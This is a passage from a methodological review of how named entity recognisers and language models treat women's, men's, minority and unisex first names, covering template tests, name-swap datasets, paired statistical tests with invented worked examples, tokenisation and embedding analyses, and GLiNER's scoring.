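The nine sentences of the 2019 test follow the simplest design, in which researchers write a few short sentences with a slot and fill it with thousands of names. This takes little work, the right label is rarely in doubt, and a reader can see everything in the sentence that might influence the system. But Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh point out in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) that such templates tend to be very short and to express a single idea. It is also often unclear why a test includes these sentences and not others.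 A recogniser trained on news has probably seen few sentences like "Charlotte is eating food".

Researchers therefore began to put names into text that other people had written. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) used online comments. When only the name in a comment changed, the highest and lowest scores differed on average by more than 0.10 for a toxicity model and by 0.36 to 0.42 for a sentiment model. The differences were larger for comments about public figures, so the choice of text mattered here too.

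*Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) applied the idea to entity labels. It takes labelled sentences and replaces the names with others from various countries, so that "Defender Hassan Abbas rose to intercept" becomes "Defender Ritwika Tomar rose to intercept". The new name keeps the old label, so making thousands of test sentences takes almost no extra work. The text also contains places and organisations, so researchers can measure precision as well as recall.

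Replacing the name in a real sentence still leaves traces of the person it was written about. For example, if "Emily" replaces a man's name, a later "his" no longer fits. The text may also be decades old, and the model may have seen the original during training. A long sentence has many words that could affect the label, which makes an error harder to explain.

### Sentences with few clues

Cimitan, Alves Pinto and Geierhos (2024), in *Curation of Benchmark Templates for Measuring Gender Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, asked which real sentences are most likely to reveal a gender gap. They suspected that some are too easy, because the words around the name make it obvious that a person belongs there. Their filter works like this:

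1. Take a sentence that mentions one person and replace the name with a blank.
2. Have BERT predict the most likely word for the blank.
3. Look the word up in a list of 25 words for people, such as "he", "she", "someone" and "woman".
4. If the word is on the list, classify the sentence as person-related. Otherwise, classify it as non-person-related.

The sentences came from WikiNEuRal, a collection with entity labels in several languages. The researchers kept sentences with exactly one person and no sign of that person's gender, then randomly drew 75 of each kind in English and in German, 300 in all. For each language, they used 685 women's and 685 men's names from lists of popular baby names for 2008 to 2021. Each of the 300 sentences served as a template for 1,370 names, which produced 411,000 test sentences.

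The study tested an English and a German BERT, each adapted to entity labelling with the WikiNEuRal training data for its language. For each template, it measured the gender gap as the absolute difference between the false negative rates for women's and men's names.

In both languages, the gaps were significantly larger in the non-person-related sentences. Cimitan and colleagues plot the gap for each template but give no averages, so it is hard to tell how much larger the gaps were. Women's names had the higher miss rate in 271 of the 300 templates, men's names had it in 20, and nine templates showed no gap. The largest gap against men's names was about 10 percentage points, in German. The researchers call the overall pattern a tendency and not clear evidence of a direction. That seems too cautious for these two models and these names, although the 300 results are far from independent because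 all the templates in a language share one model and one set of names.

Part of the result is arithmetic. If a sentence is so easy that the system finds 99% of all names, the gender gap can't exceed two points, while a sentence with few clues leaves room for a larger gap. In English, the non-person-related sentences were also harder to read. They averaged 19 words, against 15 for the person-related ones, and scored 36 against 56 on a readability scale where higher means easier. This may explain part of the difference in gaps.

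The word list is also crude. If BERT filled the blank with a surname or a job title, the filter classified the sentence as non-person-related, even though both clearly suggest a person. Cimitan and colleagues noticed that the gap tended to be smaller in these cases, so a better list might have produced a sharper contrast.

Keeping only the sentences with few clues makes it possible to detect a gender gap with fewer sentences. But it overestimates how often the model treats women's and men's names differently in ordinary text.

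### Replacing every name in a Danish dataset

Lassen and colleagues used a whole labelled dataset instead of selected sentences. The dataset, DaNE, is a collection of written and spoken Danish from 1983 to 1992. A program replaced each person's name with a random one from a given list and kept the same replacement throughout a document. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each list and model and averaged the F1 scores.

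The majority lists had the 500 most common women's and 500 most common men's first names in Denmark. For ethnic minorities, the researchers used about 1,100 Muslim first names, together with Muslim last names. A fifth list had 500 unisex names, which Danish authorities approve for any gender. Danish law restricts names by gender, so the division into women's and men's names is based on law as well as usage. Some names fitted both the majority and minority lists. The researchers counted Mohammed only as a minority name but left Sara and Ben on both.

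| Model | Majority, all | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | Unisex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScandiNER | 89.1 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| DaCy large | 86.7 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.2 |
| DaNLP BERT | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| Flair | 81.8 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| NERDA | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
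| DaCy medium | 79.9 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| spaCy large | 79.0 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 75.8 |
| spaCy medium | 78.2 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| DaCy small | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.0 |
| Polyglot | 64.9 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 42.1 | 39.5 | 57.4 |
| spaCy small | 64.8 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 61.5 |

Gender made almost no difference among majority names, except with Polyglot, the oldest kind of system in the test, which scored significantly higher than its baseline on men's names and significantly lower on women's. Minority names lowered every model's score, and the three spaCy models and Polyglot did worst on minority women's names. The medium spaCy model's gap between women's and men's names was 0.4 points for majority names and 5.7 for minority names, so a test with only common Danish names would not have shown the larger gap.

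Lassen and colleagues write that all the models did significantly worse on minority names, but their table shows one exception. DaCy large scored 86.4 on minority names as a whole, which is not significantly below 86.7, although it did significantly worse on minority women's names. ScandiNER did significantly worse on both women's and men's minority names, though by less than a point. The study's announcement therefore overstated the results by describing these two models' treatment as equal.

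All eleven models did significantly worse on unisex names, by 0.5 to 7.5 points. Mansfield and colleagues' three tools also did worst on names given to both girls and boys, but that study had only 13 such names. Rarity could explain much of the Danish result, because the 500th most popular unisex name probably has far fewer bearers than the 500th most popular woman's name. The unisex list also includes names such as Anne, which mostly belongs to women in Denmark. Removing such names might lower the scores further, the researchers note, but rarity might then be the cause. Unisex names aren't specific to non-binary people, so the result doesn't measure how well the models work for them.

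The F1 scores cover places and organisations as well as people, which makes the differences look smaller than they are for people's names. If a third of the entities were people and nothing else changed, a 3-point fall overall would mean a fall of roughly 9 points for people.

With 20 runs per list, even a half-point difference can be statistically significant. That rules out an unlucky draw of names as the explanation, but doesn't make the difference important. Lassen and colleagues argue that small differences still matter because they add up in a large archive. They treat the gap between a model's F1 score and a perfect score as its error rate, and calculate that with minority women's names this rate rose by 7% for ScandiNER and 72% for Polyglot.

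### Small changes of wording

If sentences differ so much, the results of a test with only a handful of them may depend more on the sentences than on the software. Seshadri and colleagues took published bias tests for four tasks, reworded the templates by hand, and ran both versions on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. They changed one sentiment template from "The situation makes X feel angry" to "X is feeling angry due to the situation".

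Thirteen of the 40 rewordings of the seven sentiment templates changed the result. Nine removed a significant difference between women and men, three introduced one, and one reversed its direction. Across the four tasks, the average bias score after rewording ranged from 81% lower to 162% higher. The most extreme case was a test of whether BERT-like models associate a trait more with men or with women. The models associated 22% of positive traits more with men in sentences like "X is kind", 67% when "was" replaced "is", and 6% when "can be described as" replaced it.

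None of the four tasks was entity labelling, but Cimitan and colleagues' results suggest that the problem exists there too.

Most of the changed verdicts may reflect only small differences in evidence. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 represent almost the same evidence, but only the first is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Twelve of the 13 changed verdicts crossed that threshold in one direction or the other, and only the remaining one, a reversal, is hard to dismiss.

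Some of the variation also comes from the model rather than the wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. Across three equivalent wordings, 10.5% of the answers changed at least once, compared with 6.3% across three repeats of the same wording. Rewording therefore had an effect, but a comparison without repeats would have exaggerated it.

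The practical remedy is to use many sentences. Gan and colleagues compared ways of distributing 200 answers per model across a set of 360 templates. On average, the bias score differed from the full set's score by 10.6 percentage points when all the answers came from one template, and by 1.9 points when they were spread at random over the set. The templates also varied the task and the role given to the model, so varying the wording alone would probably help less. A labelling test could likewise try each name in a different random selection of sentences.

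Changing the sentence may also alter the size of a bias without reversing it. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had small open models choose which of two names fits better in each of 30 sentences. All the models leaned towards women's names overall, but the preference was stronger than average in a sentence about a fight with a spouse.

Such preferences are a poor guide to labelling errors, though. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found that models that seem nearly neutral when asked about one group at a time often show strong preferences when they have to choose between two. The difference between the two kinds of question was no longer significant when the text contained enough information to answer correctly. A probe sentence such as "Emily is at school" has a correct label and doesn't require the system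 to choose between Emily and Thomas.

Rewording can also reveal whether a developer has trained a model to pass a published test. This could have happened with the nine sentences, which have been online since 2019. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using a test of geographic bias. The bias was no weaker under the original wording than under the new wording, but in one case reversing the rating scale raised the share of refusals from 10% to 61%. A labelling test on a language model should likewise count refusals separately from missed names.

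### Names as a stand-in for gender

The other criticism concerns the names. Gautam and colleagues argue that nobody can know how often a name misrepresents a person's gender without asking the people themselves. They cite a comparison with self-reports in which tools that infer gender or race from names had error rates from 4.6% to 86%. Leaving out names without a clear gender association makes the sample less representative, and assigning them to the more common gender creates systematic errors. Sorting people by name also misgenders many trans people and leaves out non-binary people.

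Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study what a model associates with a name, and marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about gender bias from imaginary people. They reject conclusions about real people based only on their names.

For entity labelling, this distinction answers much of the criticism. A labelling test checks whether software finds the names themselves, whereas a hiring test uses names as a stand-in for gender. A claim that a tool misses more of the names that New York parents give to girls is true or false regardless of the bearers' gender. A claim that the tool misses more women requires a further inference from the names to the people who bear them. Lassen and colleagues similarly defend their lists by noting that they draw conclusions only about groups.

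Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names with other signs of gender. They asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, legal and salary advice, and indicated the user's gender by a first name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation. In 22.6% of cases, one sign pointed in a different direction from the majority, but that sign was never the name.

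Different lists of names also had very similar effects. For race, the effects of lists with few names in common were correlated at about 0.99, and the pattern for gender was similar. But the effects of Black and White names were also correlated at about 0.99, so the lists may have had similar effects mainly because the group a name suggested made little difference to the models' output.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of hiring, uses the same neutral name in one experiment, followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". In a labelling test, this would hold spelling, rarity and second meanings constant. If a system found "Jordan (he/him)" more often than "Jordan (she/her)", only the pronouns could be responsible. But the method can't explain errors with Charlotte, because those depend on the name itself.

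### A worked test with matched names

To compare names fairly, researchers can pair each woman's name with a man's name that is about as common, has the same number of tokens, and has a second meaning only if the woman's name does.

Here is an invented test with 200 such pairs in a single sentence:

| | Man's name found | Man's name missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman's name found** | 162 pairs | 8 pairs |
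| **Woman's name missed** | 18 pairs | 12 pairs |

The system misses 30 of the 200 women's names (15%) and 20 of the men's (10%), a gap of 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could easily produce this. It ignores the 174 pairs in which both names had the same result, because they don't favour either gender. If gender made no difference, each of the other 26 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like 26 tosses of a coin. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8:

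p = 2 × (the number of ways to get 18 or more heads in 26 tosses) / 2²⁶ = 2 × 2,533,987 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.076

A split like this would occur in about 8% of tests even if gender made no difference. The gap isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

That verdict depends on the version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version too conservative and favour a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Mid-p gives a p-value of 0.052 here, while a common approximation gives 0.0499, just under the threshold. A researcher should therefore choose the version before seeing the data. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap, about 0 to 10 points, is more informative than any of these p-values. The test would need a little over 400 pairs to have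 an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

A single name can also change the result. If the researcher dropped one of the 18 pairs, the exact p-value would rise to 0.11. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of bias in the actions of AI agents, publishes all its names and repeats the analysis without each name in turn. This is good practice for labelling tests too, especially those with only a few names per group.

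### Why nine sentences are not nine times the evidence

Results for the same pair of names in different sentences aren't independent. If a system labels "Charlotte" as a city in one sentence, it will probably do so in others. McNemar's test assumes independent comparisons, so putting 200 pairs into nine sentences doesn't give 1,800 comparisons that the test can use.

In the extreme case, every pair has the same result in all nine sentences. The counts become 162 and 72 instead of 18 and 8, and the p-value falls to about 4 in a billion. The researcher has learned nothing new about women's and men's names, since the counts still come from the same 26 pairs.

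One solution comes from *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compared patients' answers to several questions with their relatives' answers. It uses an adjusted McNemar test that first combines the results for each pair. For names, let d be the number of sentences in which the system misses only the woman's name, minus the number in which it misses only the man's, divided by the number of sentences. The test statistic is then:

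(sum of d over all pairs)² / (sum of d² over all pairs)

In the extreme case, d is 1 for 18 pairs, −1 for eight and 0 for the rest, so the statistic is 10² / 26 = 3.85, the same as for a single sentence. The naive calculation with 1,800 comparisons gives 34.6.

Real results will fall in between. If r is the correlation between a pair's results in two different sentences, nine sentences give about as much information as 1,800 / (1 + 8r) independent comparisons. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 360. Adding sentences helps, but much less than adding names.

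The results are also dependent on each other because all 200 name pairs use the same nine sentences. An unusual sentence can shift the results for every name, and adding more names won't correct that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by randomly sampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of single answers. A name test could likewise sample whole name pairs and whole sentences.

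According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, these corrections can more than triple the usual standard error. In the extreme example with nine sentences, they triple it.

### What matching removes

Matching removes differences that the researcher considers irrelevant, and whether they are irrelevant depends on the question. Take second meanings. In this invented population, more women than men have a name that is also a place:

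| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Name is also a place | 20% | 10% |
| Missed, if the name is also a place | 45% | 40% |
| Missed, if it is not | 12% | 10% |
| Missed overall | 18.6% | 13.0% |

The overall gap is 5.6 points. It has two parts, which a researcher can separate by averaging the women's and men's figures:

- **Different names:** (0.20 − 0.10) × (0.425 − 0.11) = 3.15 points, because more women have a name that is hard to label.
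- **Different results for similar names:** 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 2.45 points, because the system does worse on women's names of both kinds.

A test with matched names can detect only the second part, so here it would miss more than half of the real difference in outcomes.

Matching names for frequency raises the same problem less obviously. A researcher can match names by how many people have them, as Mansfield and colleagues did for race, or by how often they appear in the system's training text. Suppose equally many people are called Emily and Thomas, but the news mentions Thomas five times as often. This imbalance is one of the main suspected causes of the gap, and its effect stays in the results if names are matched by how many people have them but is removed if they are matched by appearances in the text.

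Matching also discards names that have no counterpart. In American data, these would include many rare women's names, which software often misses.

### Cause or burden

To find the cause of an error, a researcher should use matched pairs and give each pair equal weight. Sentences with few clues work well because they make the system rely on the name. Matching on one property at a time helps narrow down the cause. If the gap disappears only when the names are matched for second meanings, ambiguity is the likely cause. If the gap remains after matching on everything the researcher can measure, gender becomes a more plausible explanation, though spelling or some other unmeasured property could still be responsible.

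To measure the burden on people, the researcher should leave the names unmatched and weight them by how many people have them. The weights can make a large difference. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of a century of Israeli first names where 2.93% of names covered 91% of the population. The sentences should be a random sample of the text that the software will process, including the easy ones. For a tool that redacts police reports, the researcher should sample real reports and use names in the proportions found among the people who appear in them. National birth records are only a rough substitute, because those people may differ from the general population in age and ethnicity.

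## First names in language models and zero-shot labelling

A name-swap test can show that a name changed a label, but not what the model had learned about that name. A pretrained model learns about first names from text, without being given a list of their genders. During training, it predicts words from the words around them, and each sentence that contains "Charlotte" slightly changes the numbers that represent the word, called its embedding. Some of those sentences are about novelists or princesses, and others are about a city in North Carolina. Embeddings also come to reflect gender this way, because "Emily" often occurs near "she" and "sister", and "Thomas" near "he" and "brother".

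What a model learns about a name therefore depends on which sentences the name appeared in and how many there were. It may also depend on whether the model processes the name as one token or several.

### Famous bearers and other meanings

In *You are grounded!* (2020), Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord tested how strongly models link a first name to one famous person. They gave eight models a prompt ending in a first name and recorded the most likely next word. For "Donald" alone, GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. The figure rose to 99.0% when the prompt mentioned a CNN report, and was still 34.1% when the prompt introduced Donald as the speaker's best friend. The prediction for "Elizabeth" depended more on context. The name alone didn't lead to any particular surname, but with the CNN prompt the model gave "Warren" a probability of 90.1%.

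The training text seems to make a large difference. GPT2-XL, which was trained on web pages, predicted the right surname from the first name alone for 50.7% of a list of people in the news. The older GPT, which was trained on fiction, predicted none correctly.

Shwartz and colleagues also had the models continue the phrase "NAME is a" 50 times for each name. They then removed the name and trained a simple classifier to tell which of two names a continuation came from. For GPT2-XL, the average F1 score was 0.55, but it was 0.97 for Bernie, 0.77 for Virginia and 0.74 for Irma. The researchers attribute the scores for Virginia and Irma to the state and a widely reported hurricane. A name's second meaning can affect what a model writes about a person, as well as how a recogniser labels the name.

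These associations affected other tasks to very different degrees. When the researchers swapped the two names in short reading-comprehension questions, one model based on RoBERTa changed its answer in 15.7% of cases. Another, trained on a dataset with many interchangeable names, did so in 2.5%. The two names in each pair had the same gender, so the experiment shows that names carry associations other than gender but does not measure the effect of gender.

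### Women's names are rarer in training text

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted mentions of 3,757 American first names in the training text of four pretrained models, using reconstructions where the original text was not public. This table shows the median number of mentions in Wikipedia, which supplied much of BERT's training text, and the share of names that BERT processes as a single token.

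| Names | Mentions, women's | Mentions, men's | Single token, women's | Single token, men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5,660 | 10,102 | 21.8% | 33.1% |
| Black | 1,566 | 21,857 | 8.1% | 56.3% |
| Hispanic | 3,372 | 8,384 | 12.2% | 32.9% |
| White | 5,968 | 28,455 | 30.8% | 61.9% |

Men's names were more common in every group. The published percentages for Black names fit a list of only 37 women's and 32 men's names, so that row is the least certain. Some of the difference may come from surnames, since a count of "Thomas" or "Lewis" probably includes people with that last name.

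To find out how rarity affects embeddings, Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit comments that mention someone called Taylor and replaced "Taylor" with each name in turn. They then measured how similar a name's embeddings were across these contexts:

self-similarity = the average of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs of different contexts i and j

Here wᵢ is the name's embedding in context i, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A self-similarity near 1 means the surrounding words hardly affect the embedding.

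Rare names had higher self-similarity in all four models. The correlation between frequency and self-similarity ranged from −0.52 to −0.76, depending on the model and layer. If this carries over to labelling, the words "is a nurse" may do less to correct a wrong guess about Nichelle than about Nancy. But the differences were modest. In the layer of BERT that best captured word meaning, average self-similarity was 0.77 for single-token names and 0.84 for the others, so the context may still provide enough information to choose the right label.

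Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had fitted rare names too closely to the few contexts in which they had appeared. Much of the support for that explanation came from a second measurement, of how far a name's embedding changes between layers. Wolfe (2022) withdrew that measurement in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* because of an error in the code. The correction does not affect the self-similarity result.

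In BERT, the more common a woman's name was, the more strongly its embedding was associated with words for family rather than career (a correlation of −0.55). GPT-2 and T5 showed almost no such pattern.

### One token or several

A tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary from strings that are frequent in a sample of text. "Emily" may well get its own token, while the rarer spelling "Emilee" may be split into "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenisers of 12 recent language models. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12.

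Among 7,469 of the more common names with reliable data on gender and race, 49.8% of men's names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, against 25.7% of women's names. In terms of odds:

odds for men's names = 0.498 / 0.502 = 0.99

odds for women's names = 0.257 / 0.743 = 0.35

odds ratio = 0.99 / 0.35 ≈ 2.9

The odds ratio was 3.36 after adjusting for race, name length and frequency, so longer or less common names don't explain the gap. But "frequency" means the number of voters with the name, not how often the name appears in training text. Wolfe and Caliskan's counts suggest that men's names are mentioned more often, which would give them a better chance of becoming a token.

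An and Rudinger tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's answers. They gave a BERT model multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded how often wrong answers containing a given word misled it. With the name Nichelle, wrong answers containing "violent" misled the model 183 times out of 5,457. Each name had a profile of several hundred such rates. They then checked whether they could tell from a name's profile which of two groups it came from. Guessing would be right about half the time.

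Among single-token White names, the profiles distinguished women's from men's more than 80% of the time. They also separated single-token from multi-token names of the same gender and race. Gender and token count therefore each made a difference with the other held constant, though single-token names are usually also more frequent, so rarity may account for part of the token effect. The profiles of women's and men's names were indistinguishable among single-token Asian names. Results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

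Nayeem and Rafiei looked for a similar effect in newer models. They made 200 pairs of names with the same gender and racial associations and similar frequency and length. One name in each pair was a single token in three models (from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families), and the other was two or three tokens. In prompts about hiring, the models' middle layers gave favourable adjectives about 2 percentage points more probability after single-token names. By the final layer, the difference had reversed. A difference inside a model may therefore not appear in its output. The researchers don't claim that the number of tokens caused the difference, because they couldn't see how often each name occurred in the training text.

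Researchers who match names by number of tokens need to check the tokeniser of each model they test, because two names with the same number of tokens in one model may have different numbers in another. ELMo avoids this problem by building embeddings from characters, and it varied least between groups in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*.

### Measuring gender in an embedding

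The film-dialogue study of romantic relationships showed that a classifier could often recover a name's gender from its whole embedding. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, reduced this information to a single number. Their method works like this:

1. Take nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he".
2. Collect 3,000 Wikipedia sentences for each word, and make a second version of each with the other word of the pair. Both words then have the same 6,000 contexts.
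3. Average each word's embeddings over these contexts.
4. Find the direction that accounts for more of the difference between the paired words than any other. Call it g.
5. Multiply a name's embedding n by this direction: gender score = n · g = n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + …

A higher score means the name is closer to the female words. The nine pairs contain no first names, so no link between a name and a gender is built into the method.

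For Llama 3.1 8B, this single score correctly predicted whether a name belonged mostly to women or to men 75.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the full embedding and 47.1% for a random direction. Many of the 470 names are used by both women and men, which makes the task harder. The score's correlation with the actual share of women among a name's bearers was 0.65 in Llama and 0.40 in Mistral 7B. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a name was male or female, the correlations were 0.87 for Llama and 0.91 for Mistral. The embedding score misses some of the gender information that the models can use.

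The score also changes with context. Mentioning that Jody is a nurse moves it towards the female end, while mentioning a job as a comedian moves it towards the male end. In most of the models, scores changed more for names used by both genders than for names used almost entirely by one.

### The same biography with different names

An and colleagues then tested whether names affect the occupation that a model predicts. They used online biographies from 28 occupations, 135 of women and 135 of men for each, without names or gendered pronouns. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and had four small open models name the person's occupation:

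28 × 270 × 470 = 3,553,200 prompts per model

For one biography of a pastor, Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis, Logan or Jerre, and "journalist" when it was Alejandra, Khadijah or Margarete. For a dietitian, it answered "personal trainer" with Duc or Hunter and "dietitian" with Bonnie. (The dietitian's biography mentions pregnancy, so removing names and pronouns did not remove every sign of gender.)

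For each occupation, the researchers calculated a bias coefficient, the correlation between the share of women among a name's bearers and the model's recall with that name. A positive value means the model recognised the occupation more often with women's names. The coefficient measures how consistent the pattern is, not how large. In the plots for Llama, recall with different names ranged from roughly 70% to 85% for pastors and from 55% to 70% for dietitians. The 15-point gap between the highest and lowest recall is about 40 of the 270 biographies, but most names were closer together.

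Only the name changed, so it must have caused these differences. But the task is not quite relation extraction, because the models often had to infer an occupation that the biography doesn't state.

It would be convenient if developers could find such biases by inspecting embeddings, without millions of prompts. To check this, the researchers calculated a second correlation for each occupation, between a name's gender score and the probability that the model gave to the right answer. These are some of the results for Llama:

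| Occupation | Women among the biographies | Bias in predictions | Bias suggested by embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 92.8% | +0.68 | +0.28 |
| Nurse | 90.9% | +0.66 | +0.12 |
| Journalist | 49.5% | +0.49 | +0.12 |
| Professor | 45.1% | +0.04 | −0.50 |
| Accountant | 36.8% | −0.10 | −0.42 |
| Pastor | 24.1% | −0.55 | −0.65 |

The embeddings predicted a gender difference in labelling for pastors but gave almost no indication of the one for nurses. They also predicted differences for professors and accountants that did not appear in the labels. Across all 28 occupations, the correlation between the two measures was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral.

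The mismatch may arise because a prediction changes only when another answer becomes more probable than the right one. If a name lowers the probability of "professor" from 90% to 80%, the embedding measure registers a bias but the answer stays the same. If it lowers the probability of "nurse" from 51% to 49%, the answer may change.

### Choosing a name for a sentence

Bhetwal and colleagues had models pick the better of two names for a sentence and also found that gender influenced the choice. Their abstract mentions six models, but their tables list five, with 60,000 responses each, or 300,000 in total. The sizes given for the Llama and Gemma models also differ between tables, so it is unclear which versions they tested.

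The odds of choosing a woman's name were 1.3 to 2.2 times those of choosing a man's. The order of the names mattered more, as the odds of choosing the first name were 2.5 to 22 times those of choosing the second. The number of tokens in a name had no visible effect, though all the names were popular.

This experiment measures which name a model chooses for a sentence, not how it labels names. A model could choose Emily over Thomas in all 30 sentences and still label both as persons every time.

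### Three ways to label without training examples

Zero-shot systems obtain a label in several ways. Zaratiana and colleagues designed GLiNER to compare text with labels directly. After the model has computed embeddings for the words and labels, it scores a span as follows:

1. Combine the embeddings of the span's first and last words into one span embedding, S. For a word of several tokens, use only the embedding of the first token.
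2. Multiply S by the embedding q of a label such as "person": score = S · q
3. Convert the score into a probability between 0 and 1: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
4. Discard every combination of span and label with a probability of 0.5 or less.

If the tokeniser splits "Emilee" after "Emi", step 1 uses only the embedding of "Emi". That embedding can still reflect the rest of the name, because the model has already combined information from the whole sentence in it.

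*The Million-Label NER* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of GLiNER that computes the label embeddings separately from the text. It can store the embedding for "person" and reuse it for every document, which makes it practical to search for thousands of entity types. The evaluation used a threshold of 0.4 instead of GLiNER's original 0.5. A name with a probability of 0.45 would be marked at 0.4 but not at 0.5, so anyone comparing missed names has to report the threshold.

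A second method uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Given the sentence "Charlotte has changed a lot in ten years", the model scores how likely it is that each of the statements "Charlotte is a person" and "Charlotte is a place" follows. The system outputs the label whose statement scores higher. The name appears in both the sentence and the statements, so the model's associations with it can affect the result through either.

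The third method is to prompt a generative model to list or mark the names. To write a label, the model scores every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. With randomness set to zero, it outputs the most probable token. The label therefore depends on the name, the sentence, the instructions and whatever the model has already written.

### How a small difference changes the label

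In all three methods, the name affects a score, and the system turns scores into a label. Suppose a system has only two labels, and Charlotte scores 1.9 for person and 2.1 for place in some sentence. Softmax, the usual way to turn competing scores into probabilities, gives:

person = e^1.9 / (e^1.9 + e^2.1) = 6.69 / (6.69 + 8.17) ≈ 45%

place = e^2.1 / (e^1.9 + e^2.1) = 8.17 / (6.69 + 8.17) ≈ 55%

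The system outputs "place", and the output doesn't show how close the decision was. Now suppose another name scores 0.3 higher for person and the same for place. The table shows the effect in this sentence and in one with clearer context:

| Sentence | Name | Person score | Place score | Person | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few clues | Charlotte | 1.9 | 2.1 | 45% | place |
| Few clues | other name | 2.2 | 2.1 | 52% | person |
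| Clear context | Charlotte | 5.0 | 2.1 | 95% | person |
| Clear context | other name | 5.3 | 2.1 | 96% | person |

The names differ by 0.3 in both sentences, but the label changes only where the scores were already close. This fits Cimitan and colleagues' finding that gender gaps are larger in sentences with few clues.

GLiNER calculates each label's probability separately instead of using softmax, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%. Scores of 1.9 for "person" and 2.1 for "place" become 87% and 89%. Both pass the threshold, and the system keeps "place" because it is higher. If both scores were slightly below zero, both probabilities would be under 50% and the name would stay unmarked. A name's small effect on the scores can therefore lead to either a wrong type or a missing label.

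### When gender in a name affects its label

GLiNER's use of multiplication makes it possible to say when gender information in an embedding would matter. As a simplification, suppose the span embedding consists of a part without gender information, S₀, plus an amount a of the gender direction g:

S = S₀ + a·g

The difference between the scores for person and place is then:

S · (q_person − q_place) = S₀ · (q_person − q_place) + a × [g · (q_person − q_place)]

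The last term is the effect of gender. It is zero if the embeddings for "person" and "place" extend equally far in the gender direction, however much gender information the name carries. If the expression in square brackets is −0.15, a woman's name with a = 1 loses 0.15 and a man's name with a = −1 gains 0.15. The difference between the two names is 0.3, which is enough to change the label in the sentence with few clues.

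Finding gender in a name's embedding, as An and colleagues did, therefore does not show that a labelling system uses it. That would also require measuring the label embeddings, which nobody appears to have done for GLiNER. The same calculation applies to anything else in the embedding, including second meanings. If the embedding of "Charlotte" contains features that city names share, those features probably affect the choice between person and place more than gender does.

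The user's choice of labels also affects which errors are possible. A zero-shot system can label a name as a chemical only if "chemical" is on its list. Zhao and colleagues found that systems built specifically to recognise chemicals produced more false positives in sentences with women's names. It is unknown whether a zero-shot system with "chemical" on its list would do the same.

Like the original GLiNER, the newer version may have inherited errors from the model that labelled its training text. Stepanov and colleagues used GPT-4o to label at least 8 million texts.

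### Few direct tests

No published test appears to compare women's and men's names in GLiNER. Zaratiana et al. and Stepanov et al. evaluated its accuracy and, for the newer version, its speed. The largest of the newer models scored an F1 of 66.5 on CoNLL-2003, but that figure covers places and organisations as well as people, and doesn't separate names by gender. Mehrabi et al. did measure the difference between women's and men's names in the older systems with fixed entity types.

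In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), three language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned names to demographic groups. The results are not direct evidence about entity labelling, because a model can classify Charlotte as a woman's name when asked and still label it a city in a sentence.

The closest evidence on prompted language models comes from Pham and colleagues. In a plot of embeddings from a Google model, popular first names form a cluster with boys' names in one half and girls' names in the other, so the embeddings contain gender information. But the whole cluster is also clearly separate from most places and other things, which may help explain why the best models found nearly all popular names.

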